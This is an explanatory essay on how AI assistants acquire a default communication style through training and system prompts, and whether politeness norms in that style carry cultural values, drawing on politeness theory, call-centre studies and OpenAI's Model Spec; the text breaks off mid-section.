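# Communication style and cultural values in AI assistants

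## What communication style is and how an assistant acquires one

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. An assistant's communication style is the way it expresses what it says, including its politeness, hedging, directness, enthusiasm and formality. Developers give each assistant a default style, which it uses unless asked for another. Users react to that default differently. An opening compliment that goes unnoticed in one office can seem like flattery in another, and a bare answer that one person finds efficient can leave another wondering what they did wrong. Some people consider these differences a matter of taste, which users can adjust in a settings menu. Others think an assistant's style carries the values of particular communities to everyone who uses it.

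Suppose a woman plans to open a bakery and asks an assistant what is wrong with her business plan. Its two faults are that it forecasts many customers but budgets nothing for advertising, and that it leaves too little cash to survive a slow start. Here are four answers she might get.

- Warm and praising: "Thanks so much for sharing this! A bakery on that corner is a wonderful idea, and your love for it really shows. Let's fix two things before you open. The plan counts on 400 customers in the first month but has no advertising budget, and if only half of them come, the money runs out in month six. You're so close!"
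- Blunt: "You count on 400 customers in the first month and have no advertising budget. If only half of them come, the money runs out in month six."
- Heavily hedged: "I may be missing something, but it might be worth another look at one or two points. The plan seems to count on 400 customers in the first month, and I couldn't quite find an advertising budget. If perhaps only half of them came, I think the money could run out in about month six. I hope this helps."
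- Formal and deferential: "Dear Madam, Thank you for the opportunity to read your plan. May I respectfully draw your attention to two matters. The plan anticipates 400 customers in the first month and makes no provision for advertising. Should only half that number come, the funds would run out in the sixth month. Please forgive the frankness of these remarks."

| Version | Politeness formulas | Hedges | Directness | Enthusiasm | Register |
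|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | "Thanks so much for sharing this" | None on the faults | Names the faults outright, after praise | High: "wonderful", "You're so close!" | Informal: "Let's fix" |
| Blunt | None | None | Names the faults at once and stops | None | Plain |
| Hedged | "I hope this helps" | "I may be missing something", "might", "seems", "perhaps", "I think", "could" | Low: suggests "another look" before naming anything | None | Conversational |
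| Formal | "Dear Madam", "Thank you for the opportunity", "Please forgive" | "May I" softens the bid for attention; none on the faults | Names the faults outright, after asking leave | None | Formal: "anticipates", "makes no provision" |

A politeness formula is a fixed phrase that serves a social purpose. For example, deleting "I hope this helps" from a reply removes no information about the topic. A hedge is wording that weakens a claim or a request. Wilamová (2005), in *On the Function of Hedging Devices in Negatively Polite Discourse*, counts both single particles and whole clauses as hedges, so "perhaps" and "I may be missing something" both qualify. Directness is the degree to which a speaker states a point outright rather than leaving the reader to infer it. Register is the variety of a language that fits a situation. It includes vocabulary, forms of address and, in languages such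 as Japanese and Korean, honorifics, which are word forms that mark respect.

Apart from style, all four versions have the same content: 400 customers, no advertising, half of them, month six. If the sums are wrong in one version, they are wrong in all four. Style and content aren't completely separate, though. "A wonderful idea" is itself a small judgment, and "could run out in about month six" gives the same calculation with less confidence.

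Researchers who try to vary only a chatbot's style often find that its content changes too. *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a chatbot called NAVI that guided people across a city map from a train station to an embassy. One version was friendly and encouraging, and the other was brief and task-focused. Both followed the same fixed route, landmark by landmark, but the friendly version added local tips and remarks about the surroundings, as friendly guides do. The paper therefore describes the difference as one of overall communication style, which covers more than wording. *CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which models culture, makes a similar distinction. It separates the content of a task from two groups of features: honorifics and idioms, and tone, formality and indirectness.

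### Face, and why people soften criticism

Three of the four answers contain words that take time to read and add nothing to the arithmetic. The most influential account of why people use such words comes from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, studied three unrelated languages in detail: Tamil in south India, Tzeltal in the Mexican state of Chiapas, and the English of Britain and the United States. They found striking parallels in how speakers of all three phrase delicate things, and they proposed a single model of politeness, friendliness included, for every society. (Linguists who work on Japanese and Chinese, among others, dispute that last step.)

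The model assumes that speakers are rational, in the thin sense that they choose means to suit their ends. It also includes the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that people expect conversation to be efficient and look for a reason when it is not. Dimitrova-Galaczi explains in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* that concern for politeness connects the two ideas, because it is the reason hearers find. When the bakery owner reads "I may be missing something, but", she takes the extra words as consideration for her rather than as a sign that the writer is bad at getting to the point.

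The detour protects face, a term that Brown and Levinson took from the sociologist Erving Goffman. Face is a person's claim to be respected and left free to act. Positive face is the desire for other people's approval, and negative face is the desire to act without interference. ("Negative" here means freedom from something.) A face-threatening act puts one or both at risk. Criticizing the bakery plan threatens the owner's positive face because it implies that she planned badly. A request threatens negative face because it presses someone to do something. A refusal can threaten both. Assistants constantly perform face-threatening acts, such as declining a task, correcting a date or reporting that someone's code does not run.

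A speaker considering a face-threatening act has five options, which Brown and Levinson rank by how much they threaten the hearer. Dimitrova-Galaczi illustrates the first four with the example of a pile of dirty dishes, and the bakery plan fits the same scheme.

1. Do it baldly: "Wash the dishes." The blunt answer belongs here.
2. Do it with positive politeness, which shows liking and closeness: "How about washing the dishes for us?" The warm answer works this way, with its compliments and its "Let's".
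3. Do it with negative politeness, which avoids imposing and keeps a respectful distance: "Could you do the dishes?" The hedged and the formal answers both belong here, although they hardly sound alike.
4. Go off record, with a hint: "I wonder if we have any clean dishes." An assistant might tell the owner that many bakeries find their first winter hard, and leave her to work out why it mentioned this.
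5. Don't do it. The assistant could talk about the choice of bread and never mention the cash.

On this account, hedges mostly serve negative politeness. Wilamová ties them to refusal, disagreement and criticism, when a speaker most needs to avoid a clash. Brown and Levinson rank positive politeness, the warmer kind, as more threatening than negative politeness because it presumes a closeness that the hearer may not feel. For example, "Let's fix two things", which is pleasant from a friend, is slightly forward from a stranger.

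How does a speaker choose? Brown and Levinson's answer is a rough sum:

$$W = D + P + R$$

W is the weight of the threat. D is the social distance between the two people, P is the power that the hearer has over the speaker, and R is how big an imposition their society considers the act to be. The larger the total, the further down the list the speaker goes. When a woman tells her sister about a spelling mistake on the bakery's sign, all three values are low, so she can say "you've spelt it wrong". If she has to tell a bank's director that the bank's lending rules make no sense, all three are high, and she may hint or keep quiet.

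The sum is difficult to fill in for an assistant. The assistant could be a stranger to the user or something they have talked to every working day for a year. It takes orders like a junior employee, but users also come to it for expert judgment. Two users could assign quite different values to D (social distance) and P (relative power) without either being mistaken. Brown and Levinson also let these values vary between societies, while the sum stays the same everywhere. So even the theory that claims the most universality gives no reason to expect one fixed style to suit every user. It predicts that a blunt answer will be fine for some people and offend others, depending on how each of them sees the relationship.

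### High-context and low-context communication

Going off record works only if the hearer can supply what the speaker left out. The American anthropologist Edward Hall based his contrast between high-context and low-context communication on that condition. Oliver (2016), in *From Class to Culture*, traces the contrast to Hall's 1976 book *Beyond Culture*. In high-context communication, most of the information is in the setting or in what people already know, while in low-context communication nearly all of it is in the words. Someone used to high-context communication will expect others to know what is bothering them without a full explanation. Hall linked that expectation to societies where people are closely involved with one another, and linked explicit talk to more individualised and fragmented ones. He placed Japanese, Chinese and American Indian cultures towards the high-context end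 of the scale, and American, German and Scandinavian cultures towards the low-context end. Hall knew that one culture can do both, and described Japanese speakers switching to a pointedly explicit mode. The contrast is much less reliable as a label for whole nations. Oliver objects that it leaves out class, region, gender and other differences inside a society, and quotes a commentator who, as early as 1968, wished that Hall would write less about undifferentiated "Americans", "Arabs" and "Greeks".

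Oliver compares Hall with an earlier writer, the British sociologist Basil Bernstein, who distinguished a "restricted code", which relies on shared assumptions, from an "elaborated code", which spells things out. Bernstein attributed the difference to circumstances and social class. Speakers have to elaborate when they cannot take the other person's intentions for granted. An assistant is in roughly that position at the start of a conversation, because it has only the typed words and perhaps some notes from earlier chats, and cannot see the user or their surroundings. Some of its explicitness therefore comes from the medium and would be there whatever culture its makers came from, so explicitness alone does not show that chatbots have American manners. Bernstein's account also gives a reason to look beyond nationality. He held that schools demanded the elaborated code and that middle-class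 children were more likely to bring it with them, so a preference for fully explicit prose can favour one class over another within a single country.

### How an assistant gets its style

Developers produce an assistant in stages, and style enters at nearly all of them.

In pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns from a very large collection of human writing to predict which words are likely to follow a given text. The collection contains forum quarrels, condolence letters, product reviews and legal notices, so the model learns many styles and has no settled preference among them. It tends to continue in the style of whatever text it receives. At this stage, developers choose what goes into the collection, which determines the languages and genres whose styles the model learns well and those it barely learns.

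The next step is fine-tuning on example answers, which Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls instruction tuning. Developers assemble prompts paired with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. The people who write the answers also demonstrate a style, whether or not anyone asked for one. If they habitually thank the user, list problems in bullet points and end by offering further help, the model learns those habits along with the facts.

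Then come the raters, the people whom developers pay or ask to judge model answers. A rater sees a prompt with two or more answers and picks the better one or puts them in order. The record of these choices is preference data. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, into four steps:

1. Raters rank possible answers by some criterion, such as helpfulness or harmlessness.
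2. Where several raters judged the same answers, developers combine their rankings.
3. Developers use the results to train a reward model, a second model that can score any answer at all.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

Some related methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the last two steps and train the assistant directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model. With either approach, the raters' choices also influence many answers they never saw.

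Coyne also lists the decisions that developers have to make, and for the bakery answers each is partly a decision about manners. Developers choose the raters who compare the warm answer with the blunt one. They write the question, and "Which answer is more helpful?" may well get a different result from "Which answer best fits company policy?" They also check the quality of the work, often by comparing raters with one another or with model judgements that the developers supplied. A rater who keeps choosing the blunt answer because praise before criticism sounds false where they come from can look careless on such a check, and developers may drop raters whose answers are too often unexpected.

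Developers then have to turn the votes into a training signal. If 60 of the hundred prefer the warm answer and 40 the blunt one, under majority rule the reward model learns only that the warm answer is better, and the 40 votes for the blunt one are lost. Developers can instead pass on the percentage, which preserves the disagreement for one more step. But the assistant still gets a higher score for warmth, so the final stage of training pushes it to be warmer.

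Coyne argues that how developers should handle such a split depends on the raters' role, which developers seldom state. If raters only apply the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time for, disagreement is noise and it makes sense to average it out. If they provide evidence of what a community finds polite, the 60–40 split is itself the finding. If they have some authority to decide for the public, they need to be a fair sample of it, and the voting rule needs its own justification.

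Preference training can shape an assistant's style without anyone mentioning style. A rater who picks the warmer answer usually records only the choice, so the reward model gets no information about whether the praise, the layout or the content earned it. Lambert recalls that the method had an early reputation for being "just style transfer", as though it changed only the surface of a finished model. Lambert agrees that the training changes style, but argues that style is central to its value and improves both what models can do and what they are like to use.

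Developers also shape manner on purpose. The RLHF Book's *Product, UX, and Model Character* uses the term "character training" for the part of training that targets traits in the manner of a response rather than its content. Companies describe the behaviour they want in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Such a document doesn't affect answers until developers apply it, for instance by turning it into example answers, instructions for raters, or criteria that another model uses to grade the assistant's drafts. Somebody still has to interpret a line such as "be warm but do not flatter" and decide whether "a wonderful idea" counts as flattery.

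The last stage takes place after training. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company running a service places before the user's first message, usually out of the user's sight. It can change an assistant's manner within minutes and at almost no cost. NAVI's two personalities came entirely from system prompts, which set the politeness level, emotional tone and content limits, while the underlying ChatGPT-based model stayed the same. Users can do something similar by typing "be blunt", but those who don't know they can, or don't know what they want, get the default.

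People notice when a default changes. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed its predecessor, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT overnight. In *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert recounts that the backlash led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back for paying users within about a day, and treats the episode as the retirement of a personality. The protests show that many users had come to care about GPT-4o in particular and did not regard a more advanced model as a replacement. It is unclear how much of this attachment was to its style, because the two models also differed in many other ways.

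### Three open questions

Linguists use the term cultural script for a community's unwritten rule about what is good or bad to say and how to say it. "Praise first, then criticise" looks like such a rule. An assistant that follows it may obey the script of some communities and break the script of others, or most people anywhere might accept it as ordinary courtesy. Linguists had evidence on this question long before chatbots existed.

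If the norms do belong to somebody, they may belong to the rater pool, meaning all the raters whose judgements go into one model. But the staff who write the raters' instructions also influence the norms, as do the people whose writing went into pretraining, and there is no reason to think these groups agree about how to criticise a bakery.

The remaining question is whether developers should treat communication style as part of the alignment target. The alignment target is whatever they are trying to make an assistant's behaviour conform to, whether they have written it down or the training signal only implies it. It clearly includes truthfulness and avoiding harm, but people disagree about whether it includes style. A developer who leaves style out can let the bakery owner choose from a menu, while one who includes it has to decide which of the four answers to give her when she hasn't asked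 for a particular one.

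## The view that style is an adjustable setting, separate from values

Letting the bakery owner choose a tone from a menu is the simplest policy, and there are good arguments for it. All four possible answers name the same two faults and give the same figures, so if she finds one cold or gushing, she can ask for another without losing anything she needs to know about her cash. On this view, an assistant's values show in what it will tell her and what it will help her do. Its manner is more like the type size on her screen, which should suit her and can be different for a user in Seoul.

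Tone is also easy to change. To make ChatGPT sound more conversational, OpenAI updated the system prompt behind its default personality in January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The owner can tell within a line that an answer is gushing, but she might need six months of trading to discover that a forecast was wrong. It seems sensible for a developer to concentrate on the errors that users can't see and to let users fix the tone themselves.

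The weightier argument for separating tone from substance is that a developer can let tone vary as much as people like and still hold every answer to one standard of accuracy. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ruled out white lies. If a user who had cheated on a girlfriend asked whether she would forgive them, the model couldn't promise that she would, however kind its tone. In the newest version, dated 29 October 2026, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a US Supreme Court decision. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the user should get both sides' arguments unless they have explicitly asked for a partisan account. The model can use its memory to save people from repeating themselves, but not to slant its account of the news.

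### Local tone and common facts

OpenAI applies the same separation to whole countries. Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, it is exploring adapted versions of its models with governments, and one pilot is a ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum. OpenAI's February statement *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) promises that localization of ChatGPT and its other consumer products may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, it must indicate in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything added.

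Requests from governments are a good reason to put the separation of style from values in writing. Suppose an education ministry asks for an assistant that discusses the nation's history respectfully. The ministry might want honorifics and a sober register, which would deprive pupils of nothing, or it might want the assistant to omit a massacre. If a company has already agreed to treat tone as a cultural value and to defer to cultural values, it will find the omission harder to refuse, because the ministry can present it as a matter of manners. Keeping the two separate lets the company provide the honorifics without changing the historical content.

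The October 2025 Spec has a similar example. A user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square, and one of the bad answers is fluent and respectful but omits the killings of 1989. It covers only the square's cultural significance, its large gatherings and Mao's mausoleum. Someone checking only the tone would approve it. Another example concerns jirgas, the councils of elders that settle disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. OpenAI marks down one answer as judgmental and lacking cultural respect for saying that modern courts should probably replace them. The approved answer is respectful, calling jirgas locally trusted, but still mentions that some of their rulings have drawn criticism for conflicting with national law or human rights standards.

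OpenAI's promise has two limits, however. The company can still remove content where the law requires it, so users can count on being told that something is missing, but not on getting identical facts. The promise also covers only OpenAI's own consumer products. OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models to follow the same principles, but doesn't require it. In another of the Spec's examples, a developer instructs the assistant to oppose affirmative action, and it does so in conversation with a user who may not know about the instruction. A ministry that built its own chatbot on OpenAI's models would not be bound by the rule about tone and facts, though it would still have to follow OpenAI's usage policies and its absolute prohibitions, which include large-scale manipulation.

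### What the style rules asked for

The current Model Spec contains much less about style than earlier versions did. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), says that the update "retires most detailed style guidance". According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI made this change because the right way to answer depends on each user's language, culture and personal preferences, and the user's feedback and context are the evidence of those preferences. This reasoning comes very close to treating style purely as an adjustable setting.

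The older rules are still worth reading, because they are the fullest account OpenAI has given of what it wanted a default style to be. (Its notes on the updates of December 2025 and August 2026 mention no change to warmth or tone.) Four of the October 2025 rules cover most of the ground:

- "Be warm" asked for kindness, gentle wit and a frank friendliness that stops short of syrup or the language of therapy.
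- "Be clear and direct" asked for a direct answer to a question, without purple prose or clichés.
- "Be suitably professional" asked the model to sound like a colleague rather than a close friend, and to be polite enough that users could show its answers to a teacher or a doctor.
- "Express uncertainty" listed phrases to use instead of percentages. A model with no leading guess could write "I don't know" or "I'm not sure". With a guess that had a decent chance of being wrong, it could write "I think", "I believe" or "It might be". If the source of the doubt mattered, it could add "If my sources are correct".

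A further rule warned against excessive hedging and allowed one apology per context.

In Brown and Levinson's terms, this default leans towards positive politeness, though it limits how much closeness the model may presume, and it cuts back the hedges and apologies typical of negative politeness. The bakery owner would probably have got a less gushing version of the warm answer. She would not have got "Dear Madam" unless she had written that formally herself.

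Whether a user can change a rule depends on its level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule in conversation, and only OpenAI can override a system-level one. Below those come developer level, user level and guidelines. Users and developers can override a user-level rule only by explicit instruction, but they can also override a guideline implicitly, through context. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly permits it to swear. All four style rules were guidelines, so a user who opened with "yooooooooo" was supposed to get "Yo! What's up?" in return without changing a setting. However, developers outrank users, so if a bank has told its chatbot to stay formal, a customer can't change that by joking with it.

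As of October 2025, OpenAI had also ruled that localization of its consumer products should never override anything above the guideline level, except where the law requires it.

| Rule | Level | How a user could change it | Open to localization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, directness, a colleague's tone | Guideline | By asking, or by setting a different tone | Yes |
| Phrases for uncertainty, limits on hedges and apologies | Guideline | By asking, or through context | Yes |
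| Optimism, curiosity | User | Only by asking | No |
| Objectivity, no flattery | User | Only by asking | No |

The table doesn't fully separate style from substance. Localization can't change objectivity, as the separation requires, but it also can't change optimism or curiosity, which OpenAI had put in its chapter on style. Read literally, the rules allowed a local ChatGPT to be less warm or more formal than the original, but not less curious.

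The uncertainty rule is a bigger problem, because "I think" often indicates how likely a claim is to be true. In the hedged bakery answer, "I think the money could run out" might be polite, or it might express real doubt about the sum. A local version that added such phrases for politeness would also make the assistant sound less sure of its facts. Experiments are needed to measure how often changing the tone also changes the substance, but the friendly version of NAVI, which included extra local tips, is one reason to doubt that developers can always keep the two separate.

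There is also disagreement about what counts as style. The old chapter on style included the rules "Love humanity" and "Be curious", and the October 2026 update cut both back. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a mistake and says he would have promoted both, since he doesn't see loving humanity as a stylistic preference that a company can retire. A supporter of the separation can agree, move "Love humanity" to the values, and keep emoji and exclamation marks as adjustable settings. That is a reasonable answer about this one rule, but the supporter then has to accept that somebody at the company must decide which traits are adjustable, and that this decision is partly about values.

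### Who changes the settings

ChatGPT's Personalization menu, as OpenAI described it in January 2026, lets users choose a base style and tone and separately adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. Claude and Gemini let users save standing instructions, which can include a preferred tone.

Most people probably never use these controls. Software users tend to leave defaults alone, and OpenAI's own conduct suggests that the default matters a good deal. Between January and October 2026 the company announced at least six changes to how ChatGPT sounds by default:

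- January: more conversational.
- February: more measured and grounded.
- Early March: fewer caveats and less "overly declarative" phrasing.
- Mid-March: fewer teasers of the "You'll never believe…" kind.
- May: more natural in everyday conversation, with fewer long or bullet-heavy answers.
- October: more concise and less flattering.

According to Releasebot, the October change applied to people on the Free and Go plans and to those who hadn't signed in. OpenAI left the main GPT-6 model unchanged on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans. The assistant's manner therefore changed for many people who hadn't adjusted any settings.

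OpenAI made that change on the same day that it retired most of its written style guidance. The model still has a default manner. What outsiders lose is a text to compare it with. OpenAI's own staff may lose something too. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, presented a set of tests for how well models follow the Spec, and listed personality and style among the things the Spec covers. It is hard to test a model against a rule that is no longer there. (Even the rules that remain describe an aim. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports the company's admission that current models don't yet fully reflect them.)

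Defenders of the adjustable-setting view can reasonably reply that a good assistant shouldn't need a menu. It can pick up the user's preferences from the conversation, as the guideline level always allowed and the new Spec encourages. If the bakery owner writes three clipped lines, she should get a clipped answer. The new Spec also keeps such guesses from affecting the facts. Infobae notes that users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. A wrong guess about tone briefly irritates the user, while a wrong guess about which facts to include could mislead them, so it is reasonable to require an explicit request only for the facts.

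Matching a user's style works best for people who write to an assistant the way they would like it to write back. Others write formally because they are using a second language or think that is how to address a machine, and they might prefer a warm reply. Matching therefore depends on a guess about what the formality means. OpenAI has itself warned against a similar guess, inferring a user's tastes from their traditional dress.

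### The good and bad examples

The Spec's sample answers pose a more awkward problem for this view. They come in approved and rejected versions, and in several of them the rejected version's only fault is its style.

In one example, a user marvels that the planets keep circling the sun year after year. A rejected answer correctly explains that gravity supplies the centripetal force and offers to say more. OpenAI labels it a violation because it "Responds with accuracy but detachment", though many good physics teachers talk this way. The approved answer agrees that the orbits are remarkable. A third answer, which describes them as a choreographed dance, is also a violation because it is too enthusiastic. An answer could therefore be true, relevant and civil, and still fail because its tone was slightly too cool or too excited.

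In another example, a user announces that they have got into law school. The reply "Congratulations! Law school is a lot of work, do you feel ready for it?" fails because it plays down the user's joy. The approved reply begins "Yessss congrats!", which suits a user who opened with "girlllllll GUESS WHAT". In some families, though, asking about the workload shows that you take the achievement seriously.

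The example closest to the bakery plan is about a haiku with the wrong number of syllables. The approved answer praises the poem at some length, suggests adding a sensory detail, mentions in passing that the syllable count is "perfectly fine for a modern haiku", and ends with more praise. OpenAI rejects the alternative because it never mentions the syllables. The rule is therefore strict about facts, as it should be if style is separate from values. But the approved answer also puts praise before criticism, which is one of the norms in dispute.

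One reply is that every example has to be written in some tone, so using "Yessss congrats!" in a sample answer doesn't imply that other tones are wrong. This reply would be more convincing if all the examples illustrated guidelines. But the example about planets illustrates "Be curious", which is a user-level rule. On a literal reading, even a user whose own messages were dry would have to ask for a dry answer.

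OpenAI can also cite *Collective alignment* (2025), which describes a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. They largely agreed with the Spec, and the company changed some of it where they did not. The survey provides some support, but broad agreement with a document that covers everything from privacy to politics is little evidence of what people think about details of style, such as exclamation marks. When OpenAI expanded the Spec in February 2025, however, Joanne Jang, who worked on model behaviour there, said that no single set of behaviour standards would please everyone in the world. Her remarks are quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. If she is right, the sample answers were bound to suit some people better than others, and the remedy is to make the style easier to change.

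A defender can go further and concede that tone involves values, while still claiming that it is safe to vary. OpenAI's localization statement is close to this position. It lists "reflecting cultural norms and values" among the things that make AI locally relevant, alongside local languages and accents, and excludes only facts and binding rules from localization. On this more modest version, whether the bakery owner hears praise first may well be a question about values, but she can answer it for herself, and her answer doesn't change what the assistant tells anyone else about their cash.

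## The view that style carries cultural values and belongs in the alignment target

The bakery owner can decide for herself whether she wants praise first, but only if she notices that there is something to decide. Otherwise she gets the company's default. Some people conclude that developers should take the same care over default style as over honesty or political balance. Their case draws on linguists who wrote about English and about telephone operators years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and on researchers who study language models now. In steps, it goes like this:

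1. Norms of talk rank goods. A rule about how to criticise someone puts candour, harmony, personal autonomy, closeness and respect for rank in some order, because a speaker often can't have all of them at once.
2. Communities rank these goods differently.
3. An assistant can't speak without following some norm.
4. When very many people hear the same default, it puts pressure on norms that differ from it.
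5. When developers can't avoid choosing between values on behalf of many people, they should choose openly and give their reasons.

If all five are true, the default style belongs in the alignment target.

### Cultural scripts and personal autonomy

A linguist who calls a remark "indirect" or "an imposition" is already describing it in English categories. In *Cultural scripts*, Goddard and Wierzbicka (2004) try to avoid this by writing out a community's norms using only about 60 simple meanings, such as "someone", "want", "good" and "because". They hold that these have exact equivalents in every language. A Korean speaker can then read a script in Korean and say whether it is right, without having to learn terms like "positive politeness" and "negative politeness".

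Three of their examples describe what they call Anglo culture, meaning roughly the shared core of countries such as Britain, the United States and Australia, where English has long been the main language. In slightly looser wording than theirs:

- When people do something, it is good if they can think they are doing it because they want to, and not to carry out another person's wishes.
- When I want someone to do something, it is not good to tell them so and expect that to be reason enough.
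- It can be good to say that maybe they will want to think about it, and that maybe, once they have, they will want to do it.

The opening script states a general value, personal autonomy, and the two rules about requests apply it to conversation. A manager who follows these rules gives up some clarity about what she wants so that her staff can feel they are choosing. This can go wrong when the listener doesn't share the scripts. In many English-speaking offices, "You might want to set some money aside for advertising" is a firm recommendation, but the bakery owner could reasonably take it as optional.

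Wierzbicka (2006), in *English*, finds the same concern with autonomy in English grammar. English has an unusually large family of phrases with "let", including "let me know", "let me explain" and "let me open the door for you". A Russian speaker would instead say something like "I want to explain", and a literal Russian version of "let me know" lacks the tactful, unimposing sound of the English. So an assistant that ends its English answers with "Let me know if you'd like more detail" would lose that tact by translating the phrase literally into Russian. It needs a different closing, which has to come from its developers or from the Russian text in its training data.

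Not all English speakers share these scripts. Goddard and Wierzbicka cite a study by the linguist Jock Wong, which found that speakers of Singapore English do not. In West Africa, speakers of several languages share some scripts. A language setting is therefore a poor guide to a user's norms.

### The case of "I think"

Some of Wierzbicka's evidence is quantitative. In a large collection of recorded British speech, "I think" occurs about 35 times per 10,000 words, and 51 times in conversation. The nearest Swedish phrase occurs 2.6 times per 10,000 words, the nearest Dutch phrase at most 9 times, and the three closest German phrases fewer than 9 times combined.

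Her explanation is that speakers of modern English feel obliged to separate what they know from what they merely think. Adding "I think" to "It's raining" removes the implication that the speaker knows it is. English has many variants with more specific meanings. "I suppose" suggests that the speaker is still considering the matter, while "I believe" suggests that they could give reasons and accept that others may disagree.

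She traces the habit partly to the philosopher John Locke, whose *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) taught that people truly know very little and should distinguish knowledge from judgement. The book had gone through eleven editions by 1710, and phrases of this kind seem to have become common in the first half of the eighteenth century. The Syrian writer Rihbany, whom Wierzbicka quotes at length, made fun of a cautious preacher who warned his flock that unless they repented, "as it were", they would be damned "to a certain extent". He reported in the early twentieth century that most people in his homeland hardly ever used such qualifications.

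The choice of recordings probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the languages, although the English figure varies from 30 to 51 depending on the kind of talk. But the count covers only one phrase, and speakers can express caution in other ways. Wierzbicka points out that German, Russian and Japanese are rich in small particles that English mostly lacks, and some of these serve a similar purpose. A German speaker, for example, can turn a statement into a supposition by adding *wohl*. The link to Locke is weaker still, since much else changed in Britain after 1690, and Wierzbicka herself says the question needs detailed historical research.

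Marking uncertainty may also be a good habit, whatever its origin. Users anywhere benefit from knowing which parts of an answer are guesses, which is presumably why OpenAI's older Model Spec recommended "I think" and "I believe" for uncertain claims. A developer who thinks the habit deserves to spread should defend it as a value and check that the wording works in Swedish, where people use the nearest phrase to "I think" about a thirteenth as often as English speakers say it.

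### Looking for a neutral style

Goddard and Wierzbicka think that a plain style, with short, relevant answers and no frills, is a local ideal. They remark that Paul Grice's maxims for efficient conversation, such as "say no more than is required", sound more like the ideals of an Anglo-American philosopher than like the natural logic of human communication. They similarly object that Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness relies on the idea of "imposition", which they consider typically Anglo. If Goddard and Wierzbicka are right, a developer can't avoid choosing between communities by stripping an assistant's answers down to the essentials, because that style puts candour and the reader's time ahead of warmth.

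Gaskell (2025), in *ChatGPT doesn't think like a human*, asks why ChatGPT nonetheless speaks like one and criticizes its human-sounding language. A developer might respond by dropping the thanks, the apologies and the word "I", and having the assistant state only the information. That would be fine for train times, but it would not help much with the bakery plan, because a bare list of two faults is still a criticism, and the owner will still find it either rude or refreshingly businesslike.

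The claim that assistants must follow some contested norm is plausible only for awkward exchanges, such as those involving criticism, refusal, bad news or personal advice, though assistants have a great many of these. When someone asks what 17 times 23 is, almost any civil answer will do without conflicting with anyone's values.

### How a service style crosses borders

Norms of talk can spread even where the language they came from does not. In *New Media Language*, a review of a book of essays, Johnson (2009) gives the example of an assistant in a Budapest McDonald's who speaks Hungarian but uses an Anglo-American "discourse". The linguist Deborah Cameron, who contributed to the book, had already examined how companies produce this manner of speaking.

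In *Styling the worker*, Cameron (2000) studied seven British call centres through interviews, observation, and the manuals and checklists she could obtain. Managers and consultants designed the style, operators performed it, and supervisors listened in to check. One checklist asked whether staff answered the phone with a smile. A directory enquiries manual told operators to sound as if they had been waiting for each call all day, though calls were supposed to last 32 seconds or less. Some operators told her they put the supervisor's requirements before the customer's because the supervisor's opinion had more immediate consequences. Preference training is similar in that the assistant talks to users, but raters' choices shape its manner.

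Anna Kristina Hultgren later compared call centres in Denmark, Britain, Hong Kong and the Philippines. According to Linguistics Research Digest's *Is there a global ‘call centre’ speech style?* (2011), the training materials in all four places prescribed much the same style, whatever language the agents spoke. Agents had to show they were listening, restate the customer's problem, avoid jargon and make small talk. Hultgren traced this style to North American preferences for informality and rapport.

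Staff adopted the prescribed style only partly. Hultgren compared Danish and British agents on eight of the prescribed behaviours. She found no significant difference on four, including thanking the customer for the call, but the Danes were less willing to engage personally on the other four, including the greeting. Cameron came across resistance in Britain too. A Scottish supermarket posted a greeter at the door to tell customers to enjoy their shopping experience, and staff and customers reportedly found it embarrassing and ludicrous.

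Yalda Daryani, a doctoral student in social psychology, and colleagues have applied this argument to language models. In USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, Daryani says that AI is "deciding what sounds polite, what sounds clear" and even what counts as a good answer. They fear that millions of people will draft messages with the same few systems and begin to sound alike, and that developers will then train the next models on the resulting text. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) add in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* that users of some tools can't choose another style. With email autocomplete, for example, writers can accept or reject the next few words but can't tell the underlying model to be more formal. In their experiment, such suggestions moved Indian participants towards American ways of writing.

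The comparison with call centres is useful but limited. Operators changed how they spoke because their employers were monitoring them, and neither Cameron nor Hultgren set out to show that callers began to talk like operators. The bakery owner is like a caller when she asks the assistant for advice, but closer to an operator when she sends her suppliers an email it wrote. I expect the pressure on other norms to be strongest in such emails, since the assistant's default style goes out under her name.

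### Evidence of a value, or acting on one

The weak version of the claim that style carries values is that a style is evidence of what the people who developed it care about. The strong version is that following a style norm is itself a way of acting on the value behind it. The linguist Claire Kramsch, quoted in Hidasi's *The impact of interconnectedness* (2017), said something close to the strong claim: "Every time we speak we perform a cultural act."

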